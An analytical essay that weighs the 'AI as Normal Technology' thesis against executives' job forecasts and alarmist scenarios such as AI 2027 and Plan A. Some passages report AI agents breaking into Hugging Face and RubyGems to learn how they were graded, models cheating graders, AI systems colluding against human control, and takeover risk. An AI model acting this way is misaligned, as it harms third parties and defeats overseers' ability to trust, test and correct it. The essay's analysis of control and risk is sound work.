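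Chess shows a weakness in this comparison, since Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a person paired with a chess computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. If other work went the same way, "people with AI" would mean people who approve what AI proposes. A forum post titled *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* objects that it is hardly normal for company heads to hand most big decisions to AI, as Narayanan himself has described.

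Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably grow indefinitely, but they want to stop capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. They see a limited role for alignment research, which tries to make AI act as people intend even if it becomes powerful. They also doubt that a person can usefully approve every decision an AI makes, because people soon start approving decisions without checking them.

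Narayanan and Kapoor list many ordinary engineering methods between these extremes. Companies can audit a system before release and monitor it afterwards. They can limit its access to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong, and use simpler, more reliable AI to watch it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this supervision to make up a growing share of human work. They also expect firms to pay for it willingly, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using.

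"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by pursuing something nobody intended, a "speculative" risk. This means that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements effectively ruled out an impact. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because observations made now cannot reveal whether one will happen.

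The distinction is useful for deciding what to study, but it doesn't show that a risk is small or that the answer will come in time. Astronomers had seven years to measure the asteroid. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* about a rapid takeoff in AI, rejects setting speculative risks aside and disputes that control can work without alignment.

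### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can't resolve the disagreement by estimating probabilities. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have records of many accidents, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes, and experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Compromise won't always work either, because a measure that protects against one future can make another more dangerous. For example, governments can more easily monitor AI companies if only a few are allowed to build powerful AI. But those companies gain more power, and a flaw in one model affects everyone who relies on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

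"AI as Normal Technology" calls for governments to reduce uncertainty, for example by monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. It also calls for them to build resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does.

| Position | Measures |
| --- | --- |
| Support whatever AI turns out to be | Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, transparency rules for developers, early warning systems, cyber defences, expertise in government, a free press and fair labour markets |
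| Support cautiously, because they could make a superintelligence harder to control | Releasing models openly, promoting competition, having several regulators |
| Oppose, with limited exceptions | Licences to build powerful models, export controls on AI hardware and software, bans on models that anyone can download |

The view that AI is a normal technology supports most preparation for economic disruption, including stronger safety nets and training, and much of the preparation for misuse. For instance, its proponents would improve the filters that catch AI-written scam emails instead of trying to stop models from writing them, since a model can't distinguish a scammer's request from a marketer's. The view discourages central control over who can build advanced AI, which someone who expects an AI takeover might consider the most urgent measure.

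Paul Ohm, a law professor reviewing their work for Jotwell, takes them to mean that new laws against the catastrophic harms of general AI would be premature, because lawmakers would aim at the wrong targets. That is fair for laws designed for superintelligence, though many of the measures they support whatever happens with AI would also help against superintelligence. Ohm also praises them for putting the burden of proof on those who expect AI to be unlike any previous technology. This rule is sensible for forecasts but not for precautions, since people put fire exits in buildings without first proving that there will be a fire. Ohm criticizes them for relying too much on resilience and doing too little about the power of the companies that profit from AI.

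Resilience also needs governments to act. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it, partly because the US federal government works slowly and partly because officials find it easier to justify restrictions on AI companies than changes across society. The essay warns that governments will be forced into extraordinary measures unless they invest heavily. Without that investment, the case against drastic measures becomes much weaker, because it assumes a better alternative is in place.

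### Is electricity the right comparison?

Many critics think AI differs importantly from earlier technologies. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. Electricity could not learn to redesign a factory, but companies could pay people to record themselves doing a task and then train AI on the recordings.

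Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do, some of which don't exist today. This has happened many times, but it depends on people learning new tasks sooner than machines do. Narayanan now qualifies the claim, saying in his July talk that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating cycle. He also said that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

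AI might also speed up its own spread. An agent that can read a firm's files, connect its software and train its staff would do some of the work that made electrification so slow. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the worst delays lie outside the technology. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks are obvious, and a more capable AI wouldn't change the institutions responsible. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast.

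Their answer is convincing for airports and hospitals but less so for software and AI research, where, as Narayanan told his audience, people have needed to adapt first. New firms can also build themselves around AI without reorganising. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

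Competition could also weaken the forces that slow AI adoption. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor saw no sign of governments rushing to adopt AI haphazardly. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, argue that competition is now pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. When asked about a race with China in Capitalisn't's *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, Narayanan called the danger "absolutely something to worry about". The 2025 essay leaves out military AI, where competitive pressure may well be strongest.

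Some harmful uses of AI don't need broad adoption, since one attacker may be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a bioterrorist would still need materials and equipment, so screening purchases protects people whether or not the attacker used AI. This is a good reply where defenders control something the attacker needs, but it works less well for cyberattacks, which need little more than a computer and an unfixed software flaw.

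### How the predictions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. Two of these were that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The prediction about forecasting may not hold much longer. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models forecast better than the typical member of the public but worse than the best human forecasters, whom they would match by the middle of 2027 if the trend continued. In one 2025 experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates than humans were when it had personal information about its opponent. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction about persuasion.

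"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) has been less accurate about control. The essay describes a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and argues that if it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The agents misbehaved in a test before deployment, as the essay would predict, but the test itself harmed another company.

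Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks. In 2025 they expected AI to favour defenders in cybersecurity, but they now think it plausible that attackers will gain the advantage.

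They also argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, they were right that ordinary engineering could control such agents, at least for now, but wrong to expect companies to use it out of self-interest.

They also believe that events have supported their claim that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. This is some evidence for the claim, but not all the warnings came promptly. OpenAI's agents had attacked the software repository RubyGems before they broke into Hugging Face, but details of the RubyGems attack emerged only in September. The evidence would also leave out any agent that hid its actions well.

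Narayanan had defended the same assumption in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra worried that misaligned systems might work together to undermine human control, so that people couldn't rely on some AIs to keep others in check. Narayanan said that if no early warning came, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't done enough of the right kind of measurement. His and Kapoor's advice to stay ready to change course depends on such measurement, which is a strong argument for funding it now.

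The prediction that AI will spread slowly has held up best so far. Most firms still use AI lightly, but twenty months is too short to test a prediction about decades.

Kapoor and Narayanan's recommendations have changed more than their forecast. They still think extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. But they now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they call for standards on how those companies govern themselves, partly to set the pace of development. They also say the threat of AI-driven cyberattacks warrants urgent action, even though they aren't yet certain that attackers will gain an advantage over defenders.

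## Reassurance from AI companies and technology commentators

In the spring of 2026, some of the company leaders who had predicted rapid job losses began to sound more like Narayanan and Kapoor. They said that AI was improving as fast as they had expected, but employers were changing more slowly. Some commentators claim instead that AI itself has stopped improving much. If true, this would be more reassuring, because it would also be relevant to AI's dangers.

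### How the message about jobs changed

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He accused companies and governments of "sugar-coating" what was coming. He thought it quite possible that cancer would be cured and the economy would grow by 10% a year while 20% of people were out of work.

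Other executives made similar predictions. Jim Farley, who runs Ford, said that AI would replace half of US white-collar workers. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that most of the tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*.

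Sam Altman's warnings were more mixed. Schneid (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen* that Altman had said whole categories of jobs would be "totally, totally gone", but also that the people affected would find new things to do.

On May 26, 2026, Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia event that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026). He said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he cited no employment figures and said the risk he had warned about might still materialise.

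Amodei had changed his emphasis three weeks earlier, at a briefing in New York. He said if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. He was drawing on the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. In the same way, cheaper legal advice might attract enough new clients to keep lawyers busy. But if each worker produces ten times as much, customers have to buy ten times as much for employment to stay the same. Amodei also said AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might therefore cause a "big disruption", as Lichtenberg reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026).

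In June Amodei returned to the warning in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that there was a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", perhaps because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. He said he had given his warnings so that people could adapt, not to be a "prophet of doom". Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) cautions that retraining and help with finding jobs may not preserve full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. Amodei's co-founder Chris Olah had told a Vatican conference much the same in the week of Altman's Sydney talk, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. News reports that presented Altman and Amodei as retracting the same prediction were therefore misleading, because Altman withdrew a forecast while Amodei mostly added a more hopeful possibility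 to his.

*Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (Bindley, 2026) described several other executives who were reassuring about jobs. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that there should "in theory" be more jobs if businesses made people more productive faster than they automated work. Meta had started laying off 8,000 people in May. Ford hired several hundred engineers because of concerns about the quality of automated work. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, predicted a labour shortage, but he had long said that AI would create jobs.

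Suleyman said in June that he had meant tasks, not whole jobs, according to Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers*. His February statement did refer to tasks. Still, a lawyer who expected AI to take over most of their tasks within 18 months would have had good reason to worry about their job.

### What they still predicted

Altman's remarks in Sydney were about jobs, and he didn't lower his forecasts of what AI would be able to do. In March he had predicted that data centres would contain more cognitive capacity than all the people outside them, possibly by late 2028 (Fortune, 2026).

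He did correct OpenAI's earlier claim that a model outperformed professionals in 44 occupations, telling CNBC (2026) on June 1 that the company should have said "at small tasks". He had underestimated how uneven the models would be. They did some things extremely well but were poor at supervising long, complex work. He also thought he had underestimated how much people want to deal with other people. In the same interview, he named loss of control, cybersecurity and biosecurity as problems that countries should not treat as a race.

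Amodei's warnings of catastrophe became more urgent. In the June essay, he expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if current trends lasted another year or two. He called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for the government to be able to block their release. In September, he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to take over the whole internet, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

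Altman withdrew a prediction about how soon employers would need fewer office workers. He conceded that the models were more uneven than he had expected, but neither he nor Amodei said that progress was slowing or that AI was safer than they had thought.

### Did the evidence change their minds?

The best argument that the change was sincere is that the predicted losses had not appeared. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment and that he didn't expect a noticeable one within a year, though he found that hiring of young workers had weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI. Lichtenberg, in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why* (2026), points out that McCrory's assessment fits awkwardly with the warnings from his own chief executive.

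This evidence counts strongly against anyone who expected large losses by mid-2026, as Altman had. It counts much less against Amodei's forecast, which gave a window from May 2026 to May 2030. If the jump in unemployment was equally likely to come at any time in that window, there was only about a 4% chance that it would come before McCrory published his analysis. Unemployment would probably start rising well before it reached 10%, so the calm figures are somewhat stronger evidence against the forecast than the 4% implies, but they aren't conclusive.

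A survey of chief executives by the consultancy EY-Parthenon also suggests that executives who buy AI changed their minds after finding that it replaced fewer people than they had expected. In January 2025, about 46% expected their AI investments to reduce headcount significantly. Tech Brew reports 24% for December 2025, and Bindley reports 20% for May 2026. Most of the fall therefore came months before Altman spoke in Sydney, and the AI companies' plans to sell shares can't explain it.

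### Who gains from reassurance, and who from alarm

Altman and Amodei also had commercial reasons to sound more hopeful. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially filed for a share offering. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI might seek a valuation of $1 trillion, and reported shortly before the Sydney event that OpenAI was about to file as well. OpenAI would also need a great many willing customers to meet its forecast, reported in Il Post's *Ora le aziende di AI vogliono rassicurarci che andrà tutto bene* (2026), that its revenue would grow from $25 billion to $280 billion by 2030.

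Meanwhile, the public was growing more hostile to AI. Il Post cites a poll in which half of respondents feared that they or someone in their household would lose a job to AI, and describes students booing graduation speakers who praised it. David Autor, an MIT economist, told Bindley that the executives may have noticed that the labour market wasn't collapsing, or realised that it was "simply bad business" to tell people their product would wreck the economy. Both could easily be true. Maurice Schweitzer of the Wharton School also saw a political motive, since the companies want to build data centres and face possible regulation.

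But alarm can also be profitable, because a company that says its product will replace half of all junior office workers is also saying that the product is very good. Stout (2026), who runs an AI company, argues that executives use fear about jobs to justify billions in investment that has yet to earn an adequate return. Employers outside the industry can benefit too. Altman told CNBC that AI was "a convenient way to explain" layoffs, and that the companies giving this explanation were generally the ones using AI least. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026), says that executives who predict AI will be everywhere are trying to get people to act in ways that make the prediction come true.

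Companies and commentators can profit from saying either that AI's effects will be modest or that they will be large. It is therefore more useful to ask how much more likely they would be to make a claim if it were true than if it were false.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI will cause large job losses, and then an executive preparing a share offering gives a reassuring speech. If the executive would give that speech 90% of the time when no large losses were coming and 75% of the time when they were, your confidence that there will be no large losses should rise only to about 55%. If the executive would give it only 10% of the time when large losses were coming, your confidence should rise to 90%. These percentages are invented. The same calculation works for an alarming speech by someone who is raising money.

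Statements that go against the speaker's interests are therefore better evidence. In 2025 Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses a model, and said it was obviously not in his economic interest. This makes his warning somewhat more credible, though proposing a tax is a much smaller sacrifice than paying one. His call for compulsory testing is harder to interpret, because a large company can afford tests that might keep out smaller rivals.

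Anthropic's share prospectus, published on October 26, is a partial test of the commercial explanation, because if the offering had led the company to play down catastrophe, the prospectus should show it. The company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

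Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence that the danger is real. US law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and a company may be sued for leaving one out but loses little by listing too many. The warnings also support Anthropic's case for itself, because its founders tell investors that they started the company largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else.

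Company leaders are most worth listening to about things outsiders can't easily see, such as how an unreleased model behaves or how customers use the current ones. They have no comparable advantage in forecasting employment, and Altman admitted in Sydney that his intuitions about it had been "just off". Labour statistics are better evidence about employment than anything he said in 2025 or 2026.

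### Has AI progress stalled?

The best-known recent case of commentators announcing that progress had stalled came after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Altman had encouraged very high expectations, but the launch went badly. Users quickly found the model making silly mistakes, and many asked for its predecessor back, largely because they missed the older model's personality.

In an essay for The New York Times, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, acknowledged that GPT-5 was a step forward but wrote that making models bigger had "lost steam". He wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 now seemed remote, and that governments should rethink policies based on inflated expectations. Sriram Krishnan, a White House official, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

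GPT-5 was poor evidence for a general slowdown. OpenAI had designed it to be cheap and fast to run, and had not greatly increased its size. It was much better than the original GPT-4, but OpenAI had released several improved models in between, so users never saw the whole improvement at once. OpenAI had made only one major release between GPT-3 and GPT-4. That same summer, another OpenAI model achieved gold-medal scores in the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. If OpenAI had saved the name "GPT-5" for a version of that model, commentators might have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same rate of progress.

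Events over the following year counted against the idea of a stall. Altman told CNBC that coding models "got really good" in late 2025 and early 2026, and then improved again. He was selling those models, but there is evidence besides his word. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the company had announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Marcus had also published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall".

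His argument about method was stronger. Companies had already begun to rely less on size alone and more on other techniques, such as training models to reason at length before answering. But when one technique becomes less productive, a company can keep making progress if it finds another. His doubt that AGI will arrive by 2027 is a separate forecast, and GPT-5's successors haven't yet disproved it.

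People who expect rapid progress have made bad predictions too. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, its share across the software industry was probably below half. In June 2026 he wrote that AI produced most of the code at the major AI companies, which adopt it unusually quickly. His mistake, like Altman's about jobs, seems to have been mainly about how quickly AI would be adopted.

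A claim that progress has stalled is easier to judge if it specifies a measure, a period and a result that would prove it wrong. One disappointing product provides none of these. The length of the expected delay also matters. In 2025, Marcus put AGI roughly eight to 15 years away, or between about 2033 and 2040. Officials who took his essay as a reason not to prepare would have been relying on someone who expected AGI within the working lives of most of their staff.

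## The case for alarm and the case for preparing without a forecast

Marcus's forecast would leave governments about seven years to prepare for AGI. The people most alarmed about AI fear governments may have only one or two. Many economists think nobody can say who is right, and in July 2026 a large group of them argued that institutions should prepare anyway.

### From faster research to loss of control

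The best-known alarming forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which is led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI takes over the work of AI researchers, and superintelligence soon follows. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write it, describes the likely result as "oligarchy or extinction" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The argument is that AI will speed up AI research, that the resulting systems will become too capable for people to control, and that by then it will be too late to start preparing.

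The argument begins with the AI Futures Project's estimates of coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes the software engineers at AI companies. In the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, meaning engineers work twice as fast. He expects the amount above 1 to double every five months. He thinks that at an uplift of about 20, a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

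The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the time required for other starting points and doubling times.

| Uplift in summer 2026 | Doubling time | Time until uplift reaches 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 42 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 months |
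| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months |

The two lowest starting points come from a study by METR, a group that measures AI's abilities. METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff surveys gave much higher figures, rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first survey covered only heavy users and the two surveys used different kinds of average. Even the lowest starting point delays the result by less than two years. Whether the doubling continues matters more, and a survey can't establish that.

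Running experiments also remains a bottleneck, so faster programming doesn't speed up research as much. For research to go much faster, AI would also have to get better at choosing which experiments to run. Assuming nobody deliberately slows development, one of the group's three forecasters gives a 60% chance that AI will fully automate coding by January 2030, and an 80% chance by January 2035.

Christiano discussed the next step, control, in an interview in November. He thinks that fixing faults in training, such as systems learning to cheat the programs that grade them, will help for the next few generations of models. But Patel reports that, in Christiano's view, no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. People would then be relying on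 research by systems they don't yet know they can trust.

The same AI Futures Project forecaster suggests that badly aligned AI might be too unreliable to automate research, which would slow this process until people solved the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that firms won't pay for AI they can't control. But an AI system can be useful on most tasks and dangerous on a few. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were both capable and badly behaved.

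Christiano has given several estimates that are easy to confuse. He sees a one-in-three chance that, on the current path, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He puts it at nearly 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). If the risk is 10% in the first year, it has to be about 25% in each of the next two to reach 50%, so he must expect the danger to grow quickly without such steps.

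Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated in September that the risk of human extinction within a decade was above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). He also judged current models to be low-risk, so evidence that today's systems are safe does little to rebut his estimate. An AI takeover wouldn't necessarily cause extinction, but Wells reports that Christiano told his Toronto audience many people would be reasonably likely to die during one.

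These numbers are personal judgements, and nobody can check them input by input as they can with Acemoglu's. But the argument doesn't need any of its steps to be certain. Someone who gives each of the three steps even odds, assuming the earlier ones happen, arrives at a one-in-eight chance of disaster. Moll and Imas reason similarly when they argue that explosive growth is unlikely because it requires several things to happen together. One-in-eight odds are a good reason to forecast something other than explosive growth, but they are also a good reason to take precautions against a catastrophe.

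### Why reacting later might fail

The last step depends on how long the preparations take. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which its announcement describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction." In this scenario, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

As Alexander explains it, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies then train AI to the level of the best human minds and pause there. Those systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AI from other companies and countries monitors them.

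The equipment for monitoring the data centres doesn't exist yet, and would take one or two years to get ready. Alexander thinks the world could go from basically normal to being run by a superintelligence in about the same time. So a government that waited until the danger was obvious might not have the equipment ready in time.

Plan A doesn't recommend waiting indefinitely, because treaties break down and a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might succeed after a decade or so. Plan A does try to show that China would have its own reasons to agree, but it assumes that the US government makes only good decisions. It is therefore more useful as a guide to what preparation would involve than as evidence that anyone will do it.

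### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027* makes many specific predictions, so anyone can compare it with events. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. By the summer, the group put the figure at 70–90%.

| Prediction | Outcome, according to the AI Futures Project |
| --- | --- |
| A score of 85% on a standard test of fixing software by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
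| Revenue of $18 billion a year for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A valuation of $500 billion for that company by June 2025 | OpenAI was valued at this in October |
| A lead of three to nine months over its rivals | Two months at most |
| Coding automation in early 2026 | Very close |
| Chinese models about six months behind | About seven months |
| China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
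| The leading company can keep out well-resourced criminals | Anthropic and OpenAI can't yet keep out AI agents |

The group graded its own predictions, and the 65% depends on how it averaged the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep these from dominating. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. The group also found an error in a graph it had published, which showed the length of programming tasks that AI could complete. Progress on this measure was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as the underlying model implied.

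Outside forecasters at FutureSearch studied the scenario before publication and thought it was too fast. A year later, FutureSearch wrote that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

Progress at two thirds of the predicted speed adds little time to prepare. After allowing for slower growth in computing power, the group calculated in February that the rapid takeoff it had imagined for 2027 would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Critics can fairly say *AI 2027* got the date wrong, but a delay of one to three years would hardly reassure a government that needs two years to build an inspection system.

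The predictions that have come true support the claim that AI is getting better at programming and making money. They are much weaker evidence that people will lose control of AI, because the scenario has that happening later. Kokotajlo's forecasts have also changed considerably. His median date for full automation of coding moved later during 2025, then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters should respond to evidence, but a change of over a year in three months suggests that nobody should plan around a single date.

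### Objections to alarm as a message

Some people object to alarming messages because the people who spread them have exaggerated before. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once predicted that AI would replace human radiologists within a few years. Smith (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, points out that hospitals hired more radiologists and paid them more. Hinton was wrong about how hospitals would use AI, much as Altman was wrong about office jobs, so his mistake is weak evidence about whether people can control a superintelligence. A quiet 2027 would not show that Christiano had exaggerated either, since a 10% risk means that nothing happens nine times out of ten. People who issue such warnings should also give the public some predictions that can be proved wrong sooner, and the AI Futures Project has made more of these than most.

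Critics also say that alarm helps the largest AI companies by making their products sound powerful and by justifying rules that only they can afford. This suspicion is reasonable for compulsory testing, but it doesn't fit the more drastic proposals. Christiano, who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Plan A would slow research, force companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The leading companies would lose much of their advantage under either proposal. However, Plan A would concentrate power in two governments, which would decide who gets advanced chips.

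People who work on surveillance, bias or unfair automated decisions worry that talk of extinction will draw attention away from these problems. Some measures, such as incident reporting and hiring government staff who understand AI, help with both kinds of harm. But a treaty on chips does nothing for someone denied a loan by faulty software, and legislatures have limited time. Still, people can judge different risks separately. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, thinks doing nothing may be the right policy on jobs, but he also calls AI a "very severe security threat" that requires action. Experiments could test whether worry about one risk displaces worry about another.

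Alarm may also fail to make people act. US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, but the AI Futures Project says its biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in the public mind. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although the group now doubts that the survey was the right measure. Alexander writes that he had been "kind of" in despair for a year or two.

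Plan A partly addresses this problem by offering a future worth wanting and a list of things to do. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". Alexander also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. If Friedman is right, Plan A could be useful later even if few people respond to it now. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*, reports that anxiety about AI and opposition to data centres had become major issues in the US midterm elections by August. So people had begun to mobilise, though blocking new data centres does not secure existing ones.

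### Economists become less dismissive

Economists used to pay little attention to such warnings, but this had begun to change by April 2026. That month, Casselman reported in *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* that most economists still saw little evidence of AI disrupting the job market but increasingly thought it could do so soon.

Imas told Casselman that he had been fairly sceptical until late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason through a question step by step. Other economists changed their minds after the spread of AI agents and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They were responding mainly to what AI could do, because the employment figures had hardly moved. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, thought people were paying too much attention to capabilities. She noted that hospitals kept paper records for decades after they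 could have digitised them.

Economists' views of the most likely outcome changed less than the range of other outcomes they took seriously. In a survey Casselman describes, most economists expected AI to speed up growth only a little. But if AI improved rapidly, which they considered unlikely but plausible, they expected much faster growth, more inequality and the loss of millions of jobs.

They also doubted that governments were ready. Unemployment insurance in the US excludes many new graduates, who may be among the first harmed. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, said that the safety net was designed for temporary shocks and that this one might be permanent. A government can extend unemployment insurance to new graduates without deciding whose forecast is right.

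In May the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in rich countries over the next ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that, weighted by confidence, almost two thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. The main result is the uncertainty, which a headline could hide by reporting only the small share who agreed, to reassure readers, or only the quarter who disagreed, to alarm them. An economist who answers "uncertain" might put the chance at 20% or 60%, or might think no number is justified.

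The panel was more confident about pay. More than half expected AI to reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers, and only 13% disagreed. A forecaster can therefore expect stable employment and still expect many people to be worse off. In a smaller Wall Street Journal survey, eight of 16 economists expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

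### A statement that "we must act now"

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". Its organisers were Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of METR, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatories. They ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief and a co-founder of Anthropic also signed as individuals, according to Silicon Canals.

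The four-sentence statement begins, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." It says this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and benefits such as higher living standards. It concludes that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore act now to understand these changes and to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

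The statement uses "may" or "could" in every claim about AI's future and gives no probabilities. It uses "must" only in the sentence about acting. Someone could therefore sign it whether they think such a transformation has a 5% chance of happening or is nearly certain.

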